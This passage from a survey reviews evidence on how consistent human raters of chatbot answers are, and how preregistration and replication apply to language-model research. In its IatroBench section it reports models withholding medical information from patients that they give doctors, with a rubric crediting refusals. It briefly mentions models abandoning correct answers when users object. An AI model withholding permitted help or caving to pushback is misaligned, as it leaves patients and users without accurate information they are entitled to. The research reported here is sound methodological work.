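Another weakness of repeating items is that people may remember their first answer. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposed a check that needs no repeated items. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the triple is circular if they prefer C to A. With a slip rate of 11.3%, about 10% of such triples would be circular, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random. This check doesn't work on the InstructGPT data because OpenAI's raters ranked whole sets of answers, and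 a ranking can't be circular.

### How often raters repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether people repeat their preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers took queries from participants' own ChatGPT histories and had a model answer each one twice, once with access to personal information about the user and once without. Ten participants came back after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%).

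If the changes were random slips, 68% agreement implies that each choice had a 20% chance of being wrong, and a true 60% preference would appear as 56%. Outright reversals were probably less common than this suggests, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a change. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 points even if all of them were independent.

Raters repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, though it is plausible. The team still used it as a reason to test its reward model only on strong preferences, which also makes the test easier.

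That reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, close to the 73.9% that raters repeated. It still had room to improve, because a repeat rate of 73.9% implies that raters chose against their true preference about 15% of the time. A model that always predicted the true preference would therefore match about 85% of the recorded choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, on moral choices rather than chatbot answers. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and details reshuffled. Depending on the scenario, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored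 the same patient.

The time between questions helps to distinguish slips from real changes of mind, because random slips should be as common after an hour as after two weeks. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models for the same person agreed less as the gap between sessions grew. Some people had started to take fewer details into account. Treating every changed answer as an error would therefore discard some real changes of mind. The study may overstate how consistent people are, because only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions.

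Averages can be very stable even when individual raters are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. This is strong evidence that the averages don't depend on a few odd judgments. But both halves came from the same data collection, so they would share any bias from the instructions or the choice of raters.

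### Whether there is a preference to measure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters' answers don't reflect a preference. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which found that people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

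Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, each needing a different remedy. The examples come from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people born in 75 countries. In each example, the same person gave very different scores to the same answer.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
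| Preference formed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Faulty question or misread task | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Real preference, sometimes unsettled | An answer agreeing with a user's view of insurrection leaders | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

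A preference formed on the spot still carries some information. The Kanye West answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. They also concede that many RLHF judgments probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. Their criticism therefore casts little doubt on an 85% win rate, but more on narrow wins or judgments about contested values.

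Asking raters the same question again can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may repeat their choices perfectly even though they are judging different qualities.

Raters in large preference datasets rarely answer the same question twice, so the team searched for accidental near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The team used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

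Both figures include differences that a careful rater should report. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or the answers were not identical, so the person may have liked one answer better. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that the team thought should affect the score. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for a wider pool of PRISM pairs. But that rate is almost the same for identical prompts as for loosely similar ones, so it probably reflects differences between the answers as well.

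The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so it's unclear how often such large differences occur.

The team judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no opinion, 14 a preference formed on the spot, four a faulty measurement and one a real preference. These labels depend partly on the team's view of what people could have opinions about. For example, the team assumed that nobody has a preference about a greeting, so it labelled all 18 cases with generic content "no opinion". But PRISM's raters scored up to four answers side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to a warmer one.

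Three of the PluriHarms pairs made what the team considered the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In one pair, about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes canceled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. In another, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their score that much and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted scores in one direction. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have had good reasons to find one version more dangerous.

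### What filtering removes

According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale, but the analysis behind these figures supports smaller effects.

The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the two equal halves. The team counted flipped verdicts by simulating samples of five raters. Compared with samples drawn from all raters, samples from only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and samples from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together, these 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150, so the published figure may combine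 both simulations. If so, removing inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts.

The team also used "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random sets of prompts that the same person had scored. Suppose that five prompts about weapons range from a history question to a request for building instructions. Ann scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and Ben scores them 5, 20, 60, 90 and 100. If their scores vary equally across all themes, Ben counts as less consistent, though his scores may reflect real differences between the prompts.

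Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the average harm rating. That would not happen if their inconsistency were random error around a shared view, with errors equally likely in either direction. Less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of -0.65). Noise could still explain this, because someone who clicks at random on the scale will average about 50, which is too low for a very harmful prompt. But people who judge case by case may also be more lenient, in which case filtering removes their view from the results.

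The existing ratings could help show whether the inconsistent raters were clicking at random or were more lenient. On harmless prompts, random clicking would make them look stricter than everyone else, while a lenient outlook would not. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender, politics and education predicted inconsistency, and found little or no effect. So the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group, but it could still remove the lenient members of every group. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

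Repeated items are more useful for measuring a study's reliability than for deciding whom to exclude. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, and in their example a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If five raters each repeated 100 items, the share they answered the same way both times would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For one person repeating 20 items, the margin would be about 18 points, which is too wide to label anyone unreliable.

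### Changing the order, the format or the tone

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment on position effects, in which Nisbett and Wilson had shoppers compare four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Data on how order affects people's judgments of model answers are scarce. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then much later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. When the two answers were identical, raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases, which suggests they were paying attention. But scoring similarity doesn't require raters to choose between the answers, so even the reversed repeats provide little evidence about position effects in pairwise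 comparisons.

The format of the question can also change the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between two answers or call them equal. For 58% of 500 pairs, the order implied by the scores didn't match the direct choice.

Much of this mismatch has ordinary causes. Raters often gave the top score of 7, so two good answers could tie even if people preferred one when they saw both. Raters also disagree with each other. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". Mismatches were more common for answers that people considered close in quality.

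The effect on model comparisons is more worrying. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its direct choices. They used each reward model to pick the best of several answers from the same language model, and people then evaluated the picks in both formats.

| How people evaluated the answers | Win-rate gain, reward model trained on choices | Win-rate gain, reward model trained on scores |
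|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Scores | 4 points | 5 points |

When raters evaluate by making direct choices, training on choices looks about twice as good as training on scores. When they evaluate by giving scores, training on scores looks slightly better, but the difference could easily be noise. A rerun that changed only the evaluation format might therefore fail to reproduce the original advantage.

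An answer's tone can mislead raters in a way that asking them again would not reveal. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write in a more confident or more cautious tone. One group of raters scored quality, another looked for errors, and a third judged how assertive the answers were. Measured against the researchers' own careful checks, raters missed more factual errors when the tone was confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

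The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks are not a perfect standard. But if the effect is real, raters could make the same mistake every time, and both test-retest consistency and agreement would still be high. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, though Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether a confident tone raises the scores or better answers sound more confident.

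Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then sometimes justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as their choice, and in 91% of these they didn't object. Many gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer.

The experiment suggests that a plausible written reason doesn't prove that someone had a settled preference. It doesn't show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, because participants never chose again and saw only one answer when they wrote their reasons. Some may have trusted the page over their memory, and 40% showed some sign of awareness.

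Wu also flipped labels in Anthropic's preference data before training reward models. Flipping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the gaps between scores shrank steadily as the share of flipped labels rose. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. Flipping all the close pairs is harsher than real indecision, which would flip only about half of them, but it shows how much worse systematic errors can be than random ones.

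### Tired or distressed raters

Working conditions could also push raters' mistakes in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, for example after reading about abuse or suicide, start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% in favor of that answer. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove the extra 3 points.

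In the Bradley-Terry model, this shift widens the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.12. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in RLHF work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and offer no direct evidence for it. Reports of psychological strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and public sources rarely show whether the same people also compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets usually lack the information needed to test the hypothesis, such as what each rater had seen before, how long they had been working, and whether they had breaks or support.

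Their audit plan therefore starts with the models. Each model would answer 200 prompts at least five times each, on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. Software would measure features such as how early comfort and advice appear in an answer. The hypothesis predicts extra comfort mainly in answers to distressing prompts, rather than a warmer tone in all answers.

A pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training, so human fatigue could have affected the model only indirectly. The pilot can show whether the measurements work, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it can't identify the cause. Companies may also have made their models comforting on purpose.

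Asking raters the same questions twice would test the hypothesis more directly. Raters could judge the same pairs at the start and end of a session, and be randomly assigned distressing or neutral material to read in between. Random slips would move about as many choices toward the comforting answer as away from it. If the hypothesis is right, more choices would move toward it than away, mainly among raters who saw the distressing material. The experiment would need ethical review, but a laboratory that already records timestamps, prompts and rater codes could first look for the same shift in its existing data.

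## Preregistered experiments on language models and their raters

The hypothesis that strained raters favor comforting answers is specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. But a team that searched existing data for a shift toward such answers could try many definitions of distressing material, time windows and groups of raters, and report only a combination that showed it. Preregistration would commit the team to one combination in advance.

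### What registration constrains

Researchers who preregister a study can still change their plans, but readers can find the changes by comparing the registration with the paper. For example, they can see if a team registered one measure of quality and reported another. However, the team can still decide not to write up the study, and a journal can reject the paper because the result is dull.

In a registered report, researchers submit the introduction and methods before they collect data, and reviewers assess the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can also point out a bad design while there is still time to change it.

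Positive results are far less common in registered reports than in ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

A rate of 96% is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis were correct, the studies would need 96% power to confirm that many. The 44% rate is much more plausible. If the studies had 90% power and false hypotheses passed 5% of the time, about 46% of the hypotheses would be true. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for risky ideas or for repeating findings they doubt. Scheel and colleagues call reduced publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible factor in the difference.

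### A replication study that lost its main claim

In 2023, a paper by Protzko and colleagues seemed to show directly that better practices make findings replicate. According to the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes preregistration, four laboratories spent six years repeating each other's new discoveries, using large samples, preregistration and shared materials. Across 16 discoveries, the replicated effects averaged 97% of the size found in the first laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The center's executive director led one of the laboratories, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*, led another.

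The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, later retracted the paper. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes the retraction notice in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The paper had stated that its measures and analyses were preregistered, but those behind the main claim were not. The notice also cites the selection of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The paper also claimed registrations for the pilot studies, but Jessica could find only a handful.

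The paper was also inconsistent about whether the "original discoveries" were the pilots or the later confirmatory tests, which affects how impressive the 97% is. The laboratories selected promising pilot results and ran confirmatory tests on new data. Effects that the pilots had exaggerated would have shrunk in those tests, so further replications should find effects of similar size to the confirmatory ones even if the laboratories did nothing else unusual. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way.

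Bak-Coleman and Devezer challenged the paper, and the investigation that followed took more than seven months. The retraction removes what looked like the best direct evidence that these practices raise replication rates, but it doesn't mean that the 16 findings are false or that preregistration is useless. It also shows that the word "preregistered" in a paper is little assurance until somebody reads the registration.

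### Proposals for language research

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer brought preregistration to NLP in 2021, in *Preregistering NLP Research*. They drafted registration questions for different kinds of study and argued that the field should also adopt registered reports.

Vaccaro's 2026 template is for experiments in which language models are the subjects, but much of it would suit a human evaluation too. It asks researchers for:

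- the exact version of each model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access if a company can change the model without notice
- the full text of every prompt, and settings such as randomness and maximum length
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether the results influenced the hypotheses
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
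- how they will treat refusals and malformed answers
- the version and prompt of any model judge
- whether they will share the raw outputs and code
- a statement that data collection has not begun.

The pilot history is the most useful addition. A researcher can legitimately try fifteen prompts before registering one, but may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected result. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other fourteen.

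The template also allows plans that depend on early data, as long as researchers write down the rule first. For example, they might commit to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and using harder questions if it is above 90%. Researchers who plan to check a result on several models must name them all in advance and report every result. A team with human raters would have to add fields for recruitment, instructions and the number of judgments per person. Vaccaro doesn't test whether studies that use the template replicate more often.

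### Registering for the next model

Anyone can run an experiment on an existing model, see the result and then register the experiment as if it were new. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Their target is p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. The protocol has four steps:

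1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis using current models.
2. Register them, with a precise rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for a company to release a qualifying model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first one.

To test the protocol, the team used two tasks where it knew no effect existed. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots. A setup counted as a hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs, so a setup counted as a hack if the model chose that day in at least 53% of them.

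The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. Setups that hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. The team then followed its own protocol, registering the study on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven setups that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

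A dishonest researcher who registered the most promising setup would still have failed at least 60% of the time. But when Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the earlier model did.

But many of the blocked hacks were probably luck. A model that chose between the two days by coin flip would have about a 31% chance of picking the second at least 53 times in 100. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached 59%, the level that would be statistically significant with 100 pairs. In the published results, 24% of all usable diary results counted as hacks, and 27% of hacks carried over to the next model. A setup that had worked on one model was therefore barely more likely than any other to work on the next. For the reviews, 12% of usable results counted as hacks and 26% of hacks carried over, so some of those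 setups did have a bias that newer models shared.

Lucky results make up much of what p-hacking produces, so they are worth blocking. But the benefit seems to come mostly from committing to a new test, and less from the model being new. In a study with human raters, the judgments don't exist until the team collects them, so ordinary preregistration already provides much of this protection. The protocol would help more with model judges. A team could register its judging prompt, then use the next qualifying model to judge which system wins.

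### Two registered studies and their plans

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Its 60 scenarios include 22 pairs that present a similar case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The main scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, graded each answer from 0 to 4 on how much important information it left out. Averaged over five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors.

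Gringras registered eight hypotheses on OSF, a public registry, and an appendix to the paper lists the departures from the plan:

- The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot run.
- The plan specified no system prompt, but Gringras used a generic one.
- The first hypothesis was that every model leaves out a meaningful amount of information, with a median score above 0.5. All six models passed in the main analysis. The registered analysis averages the scores for each scenario and excludes empty answers, and under it GPT-5.2 does not pass (p = 0.08).
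- For one hypothesis, a description of the results replaced the planned statistical test.
- Gringras did not run a planned check of the main scorer against physicians.

The missing check is the most serious of these. Gringras planned to revise the prompt for the main scorer, Opus, if its agreement with physicians fell below 0.60, where 0 is chance. Instead, two physicians, one of them Gringras, graded 100 answers for comparison with a different model judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Only seven of those answers also had scores from Opus. On these, Opus's scores averaged 1.43, while the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers are too few to show whether Opus would have passed the full check, but the gap is large enough that it might well have failed.

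The choice of scorer also changes which models show a large gap between patients and doctors. The gap in Opus's answers was 0.65 when Opus scored them but only 0.06 when Gemini did. Across all models, the gap was 0.22 with Gemini as scorer, mostly because of Llama 4. There is therefore reasonable evidence that models in general give patients less, but only weak evidence about any particular model.

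A registered test can also be uninformative. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps, and the correlation was 0.10. With only five models, it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant, so we can learn very little from the failed prediction. Readers can still weigh all these problems because the plan is public and the paper reports where it departed from it. Without that information, the first hypothesis would look like six successes out of six.

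Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, kept closer to their plan. They studied whether a language model can predict its own behavior, such as how often it will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They divided the test conditions into two parts and did all their exploring on the first. Then they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, most with numerical limits, and ran the second part once. Nine held, one held partly and three did not:

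| Expectation | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Models predict themselves better than they predict other models, mainly on two evaluations | Advantages of 0.21 and 0.17 | -0.11 and 0.03 |
| Basing practice scenarios on the real test questions improves predictions | Gain of 0.22 | -0.01 |
| Larger models describe themselves no better than smaller ones, within a margin of 0.05 | Not stated | 0.02, but anywhere from -0.12 to 0.17 is plausible |

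The figures are differences in correlation. If the study had ended after the first part, the first two rows would have looked like discoveries. The main conclusion did hold, which was that models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar froze the plan in their own code repository instead of a public registry, so readers have to rely on the repository's history to confirm when it was written. The second part also used the same models and mostly the same evaluations as the first. This makes it a good test of whether they had mistaken noise for a real effect, but a much less demanding one than a rerun by another team.

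Of the three registered studies of models, only IatroBench used human raters, and only to check a model judge. People supplied the main data in the preregistered comparison of human and AI literary writing by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. Gringras also cites a preregistered trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in which people who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time. The participants were users rather than raters, so the trial measured whether the models helped them, not which answers they liked.

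### A sample registration for a rater study

Suppose that a team wants to know whether training against reward model A gives better answers than training against reward model B. A short registration could look like this:

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Raters prefer answers from the language model trained against A. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A 55% win rate for A. The team would not change methods for less. |
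| Training and seeds | One named open model and 12 random seeds per method, with equal tuning. Each seed covers both the reward model and the language model. A's first run meets B's first run, and so on. The team uses the final version from every run and keeps runs that collapse. |
| Items | 3,600 prompts, 300 for each pair of runs, with one judgment per prompt. The team draws them at random from a named public set after registering. |
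| Raters | 360 adults in the US and UK from a named recruiting website, half of them under 45. Each judges 10 items from one pair of runs, with the answers in random order and without using AI. |
| Exclusions | Each rater also sees two checks in which one answer belongs to a different prompt. The team replaces anyone who fails either check, before looking at that person's other choices. |
| Ties | "About the same" counts as half a win for each side. |
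| Primary test | The team calculates one win rate for each of the 12 pairs of runs, then a 95% confidence interval for their average (from a t-test). |
| Support | The whole interval is above 50%, and its upper end is at least 55%. |
| Failure | The whole interval is below 55%, even if it is also above 50%. |
| Inconclusive | Any other result. |
| Secondary results | Win rates without ties, by age group, for answers of similar length, and with the excluded raters restored. |
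| Pilot history | The team tried two versions of the instructions on 20 people and will not use their judgments. |

Each pair of runs has its own raters and prompts, so the 12 win rates will vary because of differences between runs, raters and prompts together. If these differ as much as in the earlier examples, the margin of error will be about 3.5 points. The study would then have about an 80% chance of supporting the hypothesis if A's true win rate is 55%, and about the same chance of counting as a failure if the methods are equally good.

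With the same 3,600 judgments but only four pairs of runs, the margin would be about 7.5 points, and the result would usually be inconclusive. At two minutes per judgment and $15 an hour, raters would cost about $2,200 before fees, while 24 training runs of a large model could cost far more, so most teams would have to use a small model. All the seeds also share one set of training comparisons, so the study can't show what would happen if different people had supplied those comparisons.

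### Objections to registration

Many researchers worry that registration will discourage the exploration that leads to discoveries. Vaccaro replies that they can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. This is fair, but confirming each discovery then requires more data. Splitting the existing data, as Blandfort and Pawar did, avoids collecting more. A team with 4,000 judgments could explore half of them and register a test on the other half, as long as no rater or prompt appears in both. That would guard against flexible analysis, but it wouldn't show whether a different pool of raters agrees.

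Companies also replace models so quickly that a registered study may be out of date before it ends. This matters little for claims about how people judge certain answers, because a team can store the answers and show them to new raters years later, even if the model is gone. Researchers can test a claim about a prompt or a judging method on the next release, and the median wait in the study by Thomas and colleagues was about 10 days. Claims about reward models are harder to test, because outsiders can't retrain a company's closed model and would have to register their tests for the next open one.

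Registration also can't fix a poor measure. One commenter on Jessica's post argues that preregistration can improve good science but can't turn bad science into good. The rubric that Gringras gave to the Gemini judge is an example of a poor measure. It caps the omission score at 1 out of 4 if an answer offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward", and a refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department can qualify. The two physicians used the same rubric and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing the model with human experts would not have solved the problem.

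Registering that rubric would only ensure that everyone applied the same flawed standard. Similarly, a registered win rate can still reward length or a confident tone. At most, registration can make researchers name their measure early. Under the registered report format, reviewers can then object before anyone collects data.

Running cheap pilots may be the easiest way for researchers to cheat. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is much use when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because researchers can try so many versions. Scientists already register meta-analyses, even though the studies they cover have usually been published.

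Model judges create the same problem in rater studies. A team could have a model compare the study's two systems on thousands of prompts, keep the prompts where the team's own system wins, and then register a human study that uses only those. The pilot history in Vaccaro's template would reveal this only if the team filled it in honestly. Drawing the prompts after registration, using a public random number nobody could predict, would prevent it.

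A team could also register many versions in private and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF makes registrations public after a set period. Neither measure would stop someone determined to cheat, but both make cheating riskier.

### Organizing replications in AI safety

Registrations and shared files are of little use if nobody has the time or money to repeat the work. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a post by someone applying for funds to start a replication team, argues that no systematic effort exists to check empirical papers on AI safety. The applicant plans to start with a summer pilot and hire full-time staff later. The team would build each method from scratch, following the paper's description, and check whether the results match. It would then look for other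 weaknesses, such as an effect that appears in only one family of models or a badly implemented baseline.

The organizer expects most papers to hold up with at most two very minor problems. If the team and the original authors can't agree, the organizer will publish the authors' comments with its own report. It decided against offering bounties to outside volunteers because even a small replication could cost thousands of dollars in computing.

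Some readers doubted that the team would add much. One asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved significant effort. The organizer named a paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, whose authors later admitted that parts of their write-up were misleading. This example is fairly weak support, since the authors corrected the record themselves. Another reader suggested that AI companies already replicate any technique they adopt. The organizer doubted this and pointed out that the results would not be public anyway. Companies probably do know how much their RLHF results vary between training runs, but outside researchers can't use unpublished results.

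The team would choose papers partly for their influence and partly because they seem unlikely to replicate. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the share of these papers that fails is weak evidence of the failure rate across the field. Drawing a few papers at random from a fixed list would give a fairer estimate. Before it starts, the team should also register what counts as a successful replication, because replicators have as much room for flexible analysis as the original authors did.

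Replicating a paper that relies on human feedback would require new training runs and new raters. ReproHum has shown that laboratories can share the work of rerunning human evaluations. A replication team could retrain the models and send the outputs to two laboratories, which would recruit their own raters and register the analysis before seeing any judgments.
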